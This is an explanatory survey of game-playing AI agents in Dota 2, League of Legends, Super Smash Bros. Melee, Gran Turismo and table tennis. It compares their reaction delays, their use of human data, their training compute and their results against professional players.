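Handing a decision over to the network was also risky. When OpenAI suddenly let it control buyback, which revives a dead hero in exchange for gold, the network used the option badly, then adapted its whole strategy to games full of such mistakes. OpenAI had to start again and introduce the network's control gradually, from 0% of training games to 100%.

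OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game at each decision, rather than a screen image. These values covered only what a human player could find out, but they arrived all at once, as AlphaStar's had in its first matches. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) reports that the data let the system calculate the exact range of its attacks. OpenAI said it wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and that producing images for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed.

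The remaining substitute was a huge amount of practice. By April 2019 OpenAI Five had played about 45,000 years of Dota 2, and its training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day. The total includes only the chips that updated the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went on running the games and choosing the heroes' actions.

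The replay methods that reduced practice on Atari did not help in Dota 2. OpenAI's training algorithm works best on fresh data from the current version of the network. In early training, using each piece of play two or three times instead of once roughly halved the speed of learning. An agent that used each piece about six times stayed below the level of the hand-written bot. Berner and colleagues took this as a sign that their methods learn inefficiently from experience.

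### From 80 to 217 milliseconds

The one-on-one bot had an average reaction delay of 67 milliseconds. For the first version of OpenAI Five, the figure was about 80. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the second number to The Register. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 33 milliseconds, and the system looked only at every fourth frame. When it looked, an event could be zero, one, two or three frames old, or 1.5 on average, and the system could respond on the next frame:

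(1.5 + 1) × 33 ms = 82.5 ms

In July 2018, shortly before a public match against strong players, OpenAI announced that it had raised the delay to 200 milliseconds. The final paper gives an average of 217 and describes the mechanism. The game no longer waited while the network chose an action. It ran on for four more frames, until the next observation, and only then carried out the action based on the previous one. The four extra frames account for the whole difference:

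(1.5 + 1 + 4) × 33.3 ms ≈ 217 ms

The delay was five to eight frames, or 167 to 267 milliseconds, depending on when an event happened. The change also saved money because the computers running the game and those running the network no longer had to wait for each other.

Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in simple laboratory tests, and expect human reactions to be slower in a real match. OpenAI Five therefore kept some advantage, especially when an event happened just before its next observation of the game. Its delay also stayed the same regardless of how much was happening. Irpan (2019) watched the 2019 match against the champions and found its reaction times more believable than before.

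OpenAI's impression from watching games was that the system played no differently after the July change, and it attributed the system's strength to teamwork and coordination. DeepMind rated AlphaStar agents under several action limits, but OpenAI published no such comparison for reaction delay, so it is unknown how much losing 130 milliseconds affected the system's play.

Clicking speed was less of an issue than in StarCraft II because each player mostly controls a single hero. In June 2018 OpenAI Five averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute, with a maximum of 450 because it acted only on every fourth frame.

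The slower version later beat far better players than the 80-millisecond version had faced, so most of the original speed advantage was not essential. But training compute had also grown about 70-fold by then.

### Which rules OpenAI restored

OpenAI first taught the system a cut-down game and then added the missing parts. The main matches show how the rules changed:

| Date | Opponents | Result | Rules |
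|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | An amateur and a semi-professional team | Two wins in the first three games against each | Both sides play the same five heroes; no wards, Roshan or invisibility |
| 5 August 2018 | Five strong players, four with professional experience | Won 2–1 | Pool of 18 heroes; wards, Roshan and invisibility allowed |
| 22–23 August 2018 | Two teams of top professionals | Lost both games | One vulnerable courier per team; line-ups set by a third party |
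| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | Won 2–0 | Pool of 17 heroes; more items allowed |

Wards are objects that reveal part of the map, and Roshan is a powerful monster that teams can kill for a valuable reward. Both are central to professional play.

The courier rule affected the style of play. Until mid-August 2018, every hero had a personal courier that enemies could not kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), these couriers kept bringing healing items, so the heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. Many observers thought this did not look like real Dota. OpenAI switched to a single, vulnerable courier for The International, with six days of training to adjust, and lost both games. It concluded that the system needed more training and fewer bugs, and did not blame the new rule.

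The system mostly got more training, and OpenAI (2019) attributes its later success to using eight times as much compute. Between October and February it won all ten of its private games against three professional teams, and in April it beat OG. In OpenAI's tests, the April version won 99.9% of games against the version from The International, although the tests used the latest edition of the game, which favoured the newer system.

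OG had won The International in 2018, but one ranking that Irpan consulted placed the team about 11th in the world by the time of the match. He still thought the result wasn't luck, given the AI's earlier wins over professionals, and he expected that more training would be enough to beat the higher-ranked teams.

Two restrictions remained. Players could choose only from a limited pool of heroes, and they could not use items that let them control several units at once, which OpenAI left out to avoid the extra engineering.

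### Seventeen heroes out of 117

A larger hero pool makes the game harder because it adds both more heroes and more ways for their abilities to combine and counter one another. There are 4,900,896 ways to form two teams of five from 17 heroes, and about 22 quadrillion from all 117, more than four billion times as many.

The small hero pool mattered even before play began. In professional matches, teams take turns choosing heroes, and this draft is a major test of skill. OpenAI Five's network could estimate its chance of winning from the opening frames of a game. OpenAI calculated this estimate for every possible pair of line-ups, then searched for the best pick against the strongest replies. OG had to draft without 100 of the heroes its players knew. In the first game, the system's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% before OG's first pick to 65.1% straight after it.

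A poor line-up could also undo the system's advantage. After OpenAI Five won the first two games on 5 August 2018, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for it in the third. The system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% and lost after about 36 minutes (OpenAI, 2018).

OpenAI tested the effect of a larger hero pool twice, with differing results. After The International, it spent several weeks training the system with up to 25 heroes. The system reached roughly the 95th percentile of human players with the new heroes and was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level by April. OpenAI did not have time to find the cause, but guessed that the network was too small, that the new heroes needed more training time, or that the system needed a better way of choosing opponents for them.

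The final paper is more optimistic. In short training runs with different hero pools, the system learned only about 20% more slowly with 80 heroes than with 17, so Berner and colleagues suggested that an 80-hero agent could reach a similar level to the original with about 20% more training. But these runs covered only early training, and the researchers tested every agent with the same five heroes to make the comparison fair. The results therefore show how much the extra heroes slowed the learning of those five, not how well the system played the other 75. The 25-hero attempt is better evidence about professional play, because the difficulty appeared at that level.

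### Thousands of games against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could sign up to play OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, often because it was losing and sometimes before play had started. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins in 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

Only 29 teams beat the system, winning 42 games between them. The event was a much better test of unusual tactics than two games against OG, though the opponents were mostly not professionals and had only four days to look for weaknesses. By contrast, the adversary that exposed KataGo's blind spot in Go could train against a fixed copy of KataGo.

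### Rerun: the same level for a fifth of the compute

Dota 2 receives frequent updates, and OpenAI was also changing its own system, so retraining from scratch after every change would have been too expensive. Instead, OpenAI used techniques it called surgery to transfer what the system had learned into a network with new inputs, actions or layers. When it added an input, for example, it set the new connections to zero, so the network behaved exactly as before until it learned to use the new information. OpenAI performed surgery more than twenty times in ten months.

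In May 2019, OpenAI trained a second system, Rerun, from random parameters, using the final versions of the game and its own code from the start. After two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of the original's compute, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

Rerun also needed much less practice than the original, though still a great deal. It went through more than 54,000 rounds of 32 updates, and each update used 983,040 moments of play about 0.133 seconds apart. If it used each moment once, it practiced for roughly 7,000 years of play, compared with the 45,000 years that OpenAI reported for the original. The two totals may not have been calculated in quite the same way, but the difference is large.

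Part of the saving came from already knowing, from the first system, which rewards, inputs and training settings worked. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that Rerun would have been impossible without those lessons, but Rerun's compute total excludes the compute used to learn them. Surgery may also have limited the original system, since that system levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached.

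Rerun used less practice and compute but kept the shaped rewards, the scripts, the game data and the small pool of heroes. Banning the item Divine Rapier also proved useful again. Agents trained from scratch got worse when the item was allowed but kept improving when it was banned. Divine Rapier drops when its owner dies and can pass to the enemy, and Berner and colleagues suspected that such a valuable item changing hands made the rewards too unpredictable.

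OpenAI retired OpenAI Five as a competitor in April 2019. It planned to keep using Dota 2 for research, possibly on learning from less data, but no later version played professionals. So nobody has shown that a system can beat a top team while using all 117 heroes, playing from the screen image, buying items without a script, or training without rewards for intermediate progress.

### Grok 5 against T1

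A proposed match in League of Legends, a similar five-against-five game from Riot Games, would remove some of that help. On 25 November 2025 Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, to play the best human team in 2026. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would watch the game through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would react and click no faster than a person. It would have to learn by reading and experimenting.

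Sheep Esports (2025) reports that T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, accepted at once, and that a co-founder of Riot replied that he was willing to discuss it. Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, later appeared on television with T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, and warned that Faker would be in great danger if Grok had no limit on its reactions. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports that Faker said the two sides would set a limit, because a match against an opponent that dodged everything instantly would be meaningless.

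The reports leave the limit vague. Sheep Esports describes it as average human ability, while International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes it as professional speed, a much easier condition for Grok. Under either limit, a large language model may have difficulty acting quickly enough. JEV-Star, for example, used GPT-6 only for planning in StarCraft II, while a faster model issued the commands.

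With a camera, Grok would play under conditions much closer to a human's than OpenAI Five did. But it would rely more on human knowledge, as the language models that play StarCraft II do. A win would show that a system can beat professionals without superhuman speed or direct access to game data, but not that it can learn to do so from scratch.

xAI had set no date by April 2026, and there is no sign since then that the match has taken place or that either side has called it off. Grok 5 was still unreleased on 10 November, when Musk predicted that it would overtake a rival model within two or three months, as International Business Times' *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports. T1 had lost its World Championship semi-final the day before, according to Mein-MMO's *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen* (2026),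 so Grok would no longer be facing the reigning champions.

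## Super Smash Bros. Melee: human reaction times and the return of human data

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game that Nintendo released in 2001, and it still has an active tournament scene. In a tournament game, two players each control one of 26 characters and try to knock each other off a stage. Each hit adds damage, which makes a character fly further the next time it is hit. The first player to lose four lives loses the game.

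Melee runs at 60 frames per second, and players often have only a fraction of a second to respond to an attack, so reaction delay matters even more than in StarCraft II or Dota 2. Vlad Firoiu has worked on three systems for the game, which makes the effect of speed easier to follow. The first, Phillip, learned without human games and reacted far faster than a person. Firoiu then gave a similar agent human-like reaction times, and later built Slippi-AI, whose training starts with recordings of human players.

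| System | Human replays | Reaction delay | Level shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillip (2017) | No | 2 frames (33 ms) | Ahead of ten ranked professionals |
| Phillip's delayed successor (2018) | No | 12.5 or 14.5 frames (208 or 242 ms) | Close to one ranked professional |
| Project Nabla (2022) | Yes | 2 frames (33 ms) | Weak human player |
| Slippi-AI | Yes | Apparently 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 ms) | Poorly documented against professionals |
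| Faynt (2026) | Yes | None added | Ahead of 14 other programs |

### Phillip: beating professionals at 33 milliseconds

In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) gave Phillip the positions, speeds and current moves of both characters, read directly from the game's memory. Phillip chose an action every second frame. The researchers reduced the controller to nine stick positions and five buttons. Phillip could press one button or none, so it had 9 × 6 = 54 possible actions. It earned 1 point for a knockout, lost 1 for being knocked out, and earned small rewards for dealing damage, a form of reward shaping.

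Early versions trained against the computer opponent built into the game and learned to beat its hardest setting within about a day. One version learned to trick this opponent into falling off the stage. But even the worst players could beat the built-in opponent fairly easily, Firoiu said, according to Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp*. The researchers therefore switched to self-play against old copies of the AI. Their experiments typically ran 50 or more copies of the game at once, at up to twice normal speed, so two weeks of self-play would come to roughly two to four years of practice, compared with the 45,000 years OpenAI Five needed.

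After those two weeks, Firoiu took Phillip to two major tournaments. The published results cover ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th. Phillip scored more knockouts than each of them, 65 to 36 in total. One of them, Gravy, lost by eight knockouts to five and told Quartz that the AI was "definitely godlike".

These were knockout counts rather than tournament matches, and both sides always played Captain Falcon on the same stage. One player also discovered that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, Phillip did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspected that Phillip had never encountered this tactic because it had played only against itself, much as KataGo had never learned to defend its rings of stones. They trained six new networks, each with its own character, against one another. These networks did not behave this way, and attempts to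 find a similar trick against them failed.

A single network could not learn several characters at once and fell back on the few moves that worked for all of them. But a network trained on one character was a good starting point for another. Fox took 31 hours to train from scratch, but only two hours when training started from a network that already played Falco, whose moves are similar.

The researchers acknowledged the main criticism of Phillip, that it reacted in 33 milliseconds while a person takes more than 200. They replied that Captain Falcon was a poor choice for exploiting fast reactions, since many of his attacks take about 15 frames to become dangerous. This only partly answers the criticism, because fast reactions also help a player block and dodge.

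Their own tests support the critics. To handle a delay of k frames, they gave the network the last k + 1 frames and the actions it had taken on them. Agents with a delay of 2 or 4 frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around 6 to 10 frames, a delay shorter than human reaction time. The 2017 method therefore depended on superhuman reactions to reach professional level.

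### Why delay is hard to learn with

A delayed agent does not know what the game will look like when its action takes effect. If it sees the opponent jump and decides to attack, the attack begins a quarter of a second later. By then, the opponent may have landed or hit the agent's character, which can't attack while stunned. Melee has more than three hundred animation states for each character, such as running, crouching and the different attacks, and the best action often depends on which one the character is in. Small errors in predicting position also matter, because an attack either reaches the opponent or misses.

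*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) created the delay with a queue. Each action the agent chooses joins the back of the queue, and the game carries out the one at the front. If the queue holds d actions, every action takes effect d steps after the agent chose it.

The agent can see both the latest state and the queue, so in principle it has all the information it needs. But the right decision in a given state now also depends on which actions are waiting. With |A| possible actions, a queue of d actions can take |A|^d forms, and the number of situations grows by that factor. For Phillip, with 54 possible actions and a queue of seven, that is 54^7, or about 1.3 trillion.

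The factor describes the worst case, in which the agent has to learn every combination separately. A neural network can treat similar queues alike, so experiments are needed to measure the effect of delay in practice. The researchers ran theirs with IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning method that collects play from many copies of a game at once. They trained agents for 200 million frames each on six Atari games, with delays between 0 and 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games, while the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, agents trained for a day against the built-in opponent with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and those with longer delays learned more slowly and ended up with lower rewards.

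### Predicting the present from old observations

People also react slowly, yet they can catch a ball or return a tennis serve. Experiments on vision suggest that the brain compensates by predicting. In the flash-lag illusion, people see a moving object where it should be by now, rather than where it was when the light reached their eyes.

Firoiu and colleagues gave their agent a similar ability. They trained a network, P, to predict the next state of the game from a state and an action. The agent starts from the latest state it has seen, s_t, and applies P once for each action in the queue:

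ŝ₀ = s_t

ŝ_{i+1} = P(ŝ_i, a_{t−d+i})

Here ŝ_i is the predicted state after i of the queued actions. Suppose d is 3 and the agent has chosen to jump, move left and attack, but the game has carried out none of these. The model predicts the state after the jump, uses that prediction to predict the state after the move, and then does the same for the attack. The agent chooses its next action for this third predicted state, where the action will take effect.

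Most things in a fighting game change gradually, but some change all at once, so the model combines two kinds of prediction:

P(s, a) = F · (s + D) + (1 − F) · N

D is a small adjustment to the old state, N is an entirely new state, and F is a weight between 0 and 1. The network calculates all three from the state and the action. If a character is at position 10 and the network outputs D = 2, N = 0 and F = 0.9, the predicted position is 0.9 × (10 + 2) + 0.1 × 0 = 10.8. F should be close to 1 for a character that is simply running, and close to 0 when a knocked-out character is about to reappear in the middle of the stage.

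The researchers also changed the agent's training so that an action chosen at step t got credit only for rewards from step t + d onwards, since it could not affect anything earlier. In 2017 they had suspected that performance dropped because of the growing gap between actions and their rewards, and this change dealt with part of that problem.

### How close the delayed agent came

As with OpenAI Five, acting only on every f-th frame adds an average wait of (f − 1)/2 frames. With a queue of d actions, the average reaction delay in frames is:

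d · f + (f − 1)/2

With d = 7 and f = 2, this gives 14 + 0.5 = 14.5 frames, or about 242 milliseconds. With d = 6, it gives 12.5 frames, or 208 milliseconds. The researchers put the average human visual reaction time at 250 milliseconds, or 15 frames, and the shortest plausible time at 12 frames. OpenAI's calculation for Dota 2 also counted the frame on which the system responds, which would add about 17 milliseconds to both results for d = 7 and d = 6.

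In the first test of the predictive model, three agents with a delay of 13 frames trained against the built-in opponent, and the ones that used prediction did slightly worse. Prediction takes time to compute, and an opponent with fixed habits can be beaten without it. When the same three kinds of agent trained against each other, however, the one that predicted all four queued actions won by a wide margin, while predicting only two was not enough to win.

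The researchers then arranged games against Professor Pro, who was ranked first in the UK and 41st in the world. Each game used the tournament format of four lives.

| Queue (d) | Reaction delay | Actions predicted | Days of training | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 208 ms | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 208 ms | 6 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 242 ms | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The predictive agent won three games against Professor Pro after less than half as much training as the agent that lost all six of its games. But with so few games, all three wins would have gone to the predictive agent about 15% of the time even if both agents with a queue of six had been equally good. The games between agents are better evidence that prediction helps.

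Phillip had outscored players of about this rank in 2017, but its delayed successor lost more games than it won. By 2018, Firoiu had removed most of the speed advantage, but this made the agent somewhat weaker. The delayed agent still had the advantages of reading the game's memory and being able to issue 1,800 commands a minute, while even StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

A longer delay also requires more calculation, because the agent has to predict every queued action before it can choose the next. With a queue of nine, the agent was too slow to run in real time and so could not play against people. The model also treated the opponent as part of the environment, predicting the opponent's actions without accounting for the fact that the opponent was making choices too.

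Work on delayed self-play agents continued for a while. *The Phillip AI*, a copy of the project's documentation, lists the best agents under a folder named "delay18". If the 18 refers to game frames, their delay was 300 milliseconds, but the documentation doesn't give the unit or any match results.

### Why human replays came back

In 2019, programmer Jas Laferriere started Project Slippi, which let people play Melee online and record their games. A Slippi replay stores the state of the game and both players' controller inputs on every frame. According to *Transfer Learning on Character Matchups in Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Hamelink, 2025), these files gave researchers detailed training data without having to interpret video. Firoiu later published more than half a million replays.

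vladfi1, in *Slippi-AI (Phillip II)*, describes the new system as Phillip's successor (vladfi1 is Firoiu's username). The original learned only by reinforcement learning. Slippi-AI begins with behaviour cloning on Slippi replays, which makes it play much more like a human, and then improves through self-play. *Julia Slippi Ai*, a set of notes on its code by another programmer, adds that the self-play stage keeps the policy close to the one that imitated people. DeepMind had done the same with AlphaStar.

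Cloning also makes a much larger set of actions practical. Expert players depend on precise stick angles and quick sequences of inputs that an agent is unlikely to discover by pressing buttons at random. Phillip had 54 actions, while Slippi-AI's code can represent 61,880, combining any of 728 settings of the buttons, triggers and second stick with any of 85 positions of the main stick.

Melee therefore counts as a case where human data returned, but this does not mean that a strong agent needs it. Phillip beat professionals without training on replays, and the large replay collections did not exist when Firoiu built it. A fair test would be to train an agent from scratch with Slippi-AI's full set of commands and a human-like delay, but no one has published such a result.

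Slippi-AI has an adjustable delay. The notes describe a queue that holds back the agent's commands, as in the 2018 system. Released agents that other researchers tested in 2026, apparently all versions of Slippi-AI, had delays of 21 or 24 frames (350 or 400 milliseconds). Both delays are longer than the average human reaction time in simple tests. They are also far longer than the |A|^d formula would suggest is possible, since 61,880 commands and a queue of 21 give a factor of about 10^100.

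Slippi-AI's strength against top professionals at these delays is harder to establish. vladfi1 mentions a video of a player called Aklo facing the new bot but gives no scores. For some time Firoiu released no trained agents because he worried that people would use them to cheat in online games.

### Imitators that seem to react like people

*Project Nabla* (2022), led by a different researcher, took an approach similar to Slippi-AI's. Its agent first learned to imitate the players in nearly 100,000 tournament replays, then trained through self-play with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation policy. The imitation stage took a few days on one ordinary graphics card.

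Nabla's delay was only two frames, the same as Phillip's, while its developer put human delay at around 18. Even so, the developer found that agents given a little reinforcement learning often still played as if they had human reactions. With more of it, they increasingly exploited their real speed and looked less human.

Behaviour cloning is a likely explanation. Players in the replays take time to see an attack and respond to it, so a network that copies them also learns the delay. The network could act earlier, but it has no examples of doing so. But in reinforcement learning, an agent that happens to respond sooner wins more often, so training encourages faster responses.

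The finding of human-like timing rests on what people noticed while watching and playing against the agents, and the developer did not measure the agents' response times. Some players did not realise they were facing a program. The agents were also weak. The Falco agent trained to copy human play won fewer than 30% of its lives against the built-in opponent's hardest setting, and more than 80% after reinforcement learning. Professionals and commentators thought the agents mostly played like ordinary low-level players, though they praised some of the agents' attacks. Human-like timing at this level of play does not show that an agent could keep it while learning to beat professionals.

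### Transformers trained on replays

More recent Melee agents use transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, to predict a player's next controller input from the preceding few seconds of play. Hamelink trained four such agents by imitation alone, each on about 16,000 replays. The agent trained only on games between two Foxes won 81% of its Fox games against the built-in opponent at its hardest setting. It won 23% when both sides played Falco and none when both played Marth, a character very different from Fox.

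An agent trained on games without any Fox players lost every Fox game. After some further training on Fox replays, it won 29%. An earlier transformer by Eric Gu, on which Hamelink based his own, had won about 95%. These agents copied people without practising for themselves, and Firoiu considers the built-in opponent a low standard.

*Faynt* (Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2026) went much further from the same starting point. It trained two transformers, with 10 million and 75 million parameters, on about 840,000 replays from players in the upper online ranks. The replays contain more than nine years of play, counting each game once for each player. The planned budgets for the main training runs on these replays were $100 and $200, though tuning and failed runs cost extra.

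The researchers then trained both networks further on wins by higher-ranked players, and used the large network's predictions to teach the small one. This more selective use of human data, which had also helped in AlphaStar Unplugged, greatly improved the networks' play before any reinforcement learning. In a 152-game test against other programs, the small network won 69.7% of its games after these stages, while the large one had won 45.4% without them.

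The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, used only games between two Foxes, but each of Faynt's final networks could play all 26 characters because it had already learned from replays covering the whole cast. Phillip's training had not given it that range. Faynt's small network won 240 of 244 games against fourteen released agents. In each game, both sides played the same character, and the opponent had trained to play it.

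Faynt had a large speed advantage in those games. Its opponents kept their delays of 21 or 24 frames, while Janati and colleagues added none to Faynt because they wanted to build the strongest possible player. The test software also paused the game until both sides had chosen their commands, although in a separate test the small network needed 5.2 milliseconds per decision, well within the 16.7 milliseconds that each frame lasts.

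Speed is unlikely to explain the whole result, because Faynt also won all 68 games against a private version of Slippi-AI with no delay. But it is unclear how strong this version was compared with the released agents, and the researchers did not isolate the effect of the delay in the other games. To do that, they would have to train Faynt with a delay of 21 frames and repeat the matches.

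## Gran Turismo and table tennis: speed, sight and physical limits

Sony AI retrained a racing agent with human-like reaction delays, and it still set faster laps than the best human players. Later agents also learned to race without exact track data. But when Sony AI moved from simulated racing to real table tennis, its robot relied on superhuman reactions, which Sony AI then made slightly faster.

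### Gran Turismo Sophy's defeat and rematch

Gran Turismo is a PlayStation series that closely imitates the physics of real cars. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy was trained to play it. Sophy learned from scratch, without recordings of human driving. It adjusted its steering and its acceleration or braking ten times a second, and acting more often brought no substantial gain.

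Gran Turismo runs only in real time, but Sophy could drive up to 20 cars at once on each of 10 to 20 PlayStations. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the players in a reference dataset. It then trained for at least nine more days to gain a few tenths of a second per lap. By the end it had driven for more than 45,000 hours, or over five years.

Sophy's main reward was the distance it advanced along the track at each step. This was not enough to make it race, because it could earn plenty by following a fast opponent without risking a pass. The researchers therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars:

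passing reward = Σ (dᵢ − dᵢ′)

Here dᵢ and dᵢ′ are how many metres opponent i is ahead of Sophy before and after the step. Both are negative for a car behind. If Sophy closes from 10 metres to 9 behind one car, it gains 1. If another car closes from 12 metres to 10 behind Sophy in the same step, Sophy loses 2, so the total is −1.

Sophy also lost reward for leaving the track, hitting walls and colliding with other cars. Racing stewards judge who caused a collision using rules that leave room for interpretation. When the researchers tried to imitate those judgements, stewards and test drivers found the agents much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers therefore penalised Sophy for any collision, whoever was at fault, and added extra penalties for likely fouls.

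A retired Gran Turismo competitor also picked out critical racing situations for Sophy to practise, and a committee chose which trained versions would race. Self-play alone prepared Sophy badly for human drivers, who sometimes brake slightly earlier than it would. An agent trained only against copies of itself could hit them from behind and receive a penalty. The researchers therefore also trained Sophy against older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers.

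On 2 July 2021, three leading players tried to beat Sophy's lap times on an empty track. They could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap (seconds) | Sophy's lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 | 106.417 |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 | 114.249 |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 | 193.080 |

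Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, faster than the lap he had failed to beat. Sophy's average over 100 laps at Maggiore was about equal to the best recorded human time, so its lead there was small.

Racing in traffic was harder. The same day, four Sophy cars lost a three-race team event to four of Japan's best players, by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, changed the training and improved the mix of opponents. Sophy won the rematch on 21 October by 104 points to 52. In the last race, its leading car collided with a human driver, slid off the track and fell to last place, but still won.

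Sophy's strategy remained weak. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when this left its opponent enough room to pass it back. It also took risks to overtake cars that would soon have to slow down for a penalty.

### Adding a human reaction delay

In these races, Sophy took about 23 to 30 milliseconds to receive data and choose an action. Wurman and colleagues cite 200 to 250 milliseconds as a common figure for professional athletes' reaction times. They retrained Sophy with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds for solo laps at Maggiore, and report that its lap times were superhuman with all three.

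The paper does not give those lap times, so it is unclear how much the delay slowed Sophy. But Maggiore was a demanding track for the test because Sophy's lead over the best humans was smallest there. A car travelling at 200 km/h covers almost 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, yet Sophy still drove fast enough.

An empty track is also a relatively easy setting for a slow-reacting agent. Sophy received a map of roughly the next six seconds of road, so it could prepare for a corner long before reaching it. An opponent who brakes or changes direction gives much less warning. The researchers showed that Sophy could set record laps without fast reactions, but they did not repeat the team races with a delay, so they did not test whether it could also beat champions in traffic that way.

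The delayed agent still received exact data. The map gave it the three-dimensional position of points along both edges and the centre of the road, and it always received the load and slip of each tyre. In races, Sophy also received the position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars, including those behind it. Human players had to judge all this from the screen, the mirrors and the feel of the controls. They had some advantages, such as seeing the kerbs, changing gear themselves and adjusting the steering and pedals more smoothly.

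### Driving from the screen

In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to race without the map. It played Gran Turismo 7, a newer game, using an image of the road ahead, shrunk to 64×64 pixels. It also received measurements a real car could make on board, such as its speed, acceleration and recent steering.

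The map still played a part in training. Sophy and the vision-based agent each learned with two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates the future reward each action will bring. Vasco and colleagues gave the two networks different information:

action = actor(image, car's motion)

estimated reward = critic(map, car's motion, action)

Suppose the road bends sharply just beyond a hill. The image shows only the top of the hill, but the critic has the map and estimates a reward of 8 for braking and 3 for accelerating. Training adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly, so it learns to brake when it sees that hill. Only the actor drives after training, so the agent no longer needs the map.

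When the researchers gave the critic images instead of the map, the agents became slower, and one of five training runs failed to learn to drive properly. Privileged information was therefore still important for training, even though the finished agent could race without it.

The researchers compared the agent's laps with the fastest time set by any human player in the same car and conditions:

| Track | Human players | Agent's laps that beat the fastest human |
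|---|---|---|
| Monza | 138,306 | 94.0% |
| Tokyo Expressway | 131,598 | 99.8% |
| Spa | 144,308 | 100% |

Its lap times were also comparable to those of a Sophy agent retrained for the newer game. It lost time to Sophy mainly in corners, where an exact view of the road ahead helps a driver choose the right speed.

In those tests, however, the game paused while the agent chose each action. When the same agents drove at Monza in real time, they beat the fastest human in 69.3% of laps. Agents that had also trained in real time beat the fastest human in only 7.45% of laps. The researchers did not add a human-like reaction delay, so no Gran Turismo agent has yet combined human-like reactions with driving from the screen.

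The agent also depended on familiar scenery. Agents trained at one time of day could not complete a lap at another, when the light and clouds had changed, though such a change would hardly stop a human champion.

Other cars make driving from images harder because they can hide one another and the road. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with a memory to track cars it can no longer see. During training, the critic also received the exact positions of up to seven cars ahead and seven behind. The finished agent started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers and consistently finished first, by a larger margin than a human champion did against the same opponents. It did not race against people, so it has not repeated Sophy's win over a team of champions.

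### Ace: faster senses, but a real arm

Sony AI's table tennis robot, Ace, must play in real time with a purpose-built arm whose motors limit how quickly it can reach the ball and how hard it can hit. According to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), project leader Peter Dürr said competitive play needs at least eight joints: three to position the racket, two to angle it and three to control the speed and strength of the shot.

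Ace's senses are much less like a person's. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, while three event-based sensors, which register only changes in brightness, help measure its spin. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the robot's total delay at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at a steady 20 metres per second would travel about 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres, more than the length of the table, during a player's. People therefore have to anticipate fast shots, while Ace can respond to much more of the ball's flight.

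Ace learned to rally in simulation and could then play on the real table without further training. As with the vision-based racing agent, its critic had perfect information during training, while its actor learned from the kind of sensor data it would have in a match. Dürr doubted this would work for a physical robot until he saw the results.

Unlike Sophy, Ace used human data. Its simulated training started from situations in recorded human play, according to Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players*. The recordings gave Ace realistic balls to practise against, but it learned its responses through reinforcement learning rather than behaviour cloning.

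Matches with people also exposed mistakes in the simulator. When opponents hit harder smashes, the researchers found that their model slowed very fast balls too much and made them drop too early. Unlike a Go program's practice games, a table tennis simulation has to approximate air resistance and the contact between ball and racket, so data from real play remain useful even if the robot never copies a human stroke.

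### From elite players to professionals

In April 2025, Ace won three of its five matches against elite players and lost both of its matches against professionals. SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros* describes the elite players as having more than ten years' experience and having competed in regional or national championships. All the matches followed official rules, with licensed umpires.

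Accounts differ on when Ace first won a game against a professional. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives December 2025, but SlashGear and Gizmodo report that Ace had already won one game in April, in a match it lost. December was probably its first win in a full match, which consists of several games. Ace played two professionals that month and beat one.

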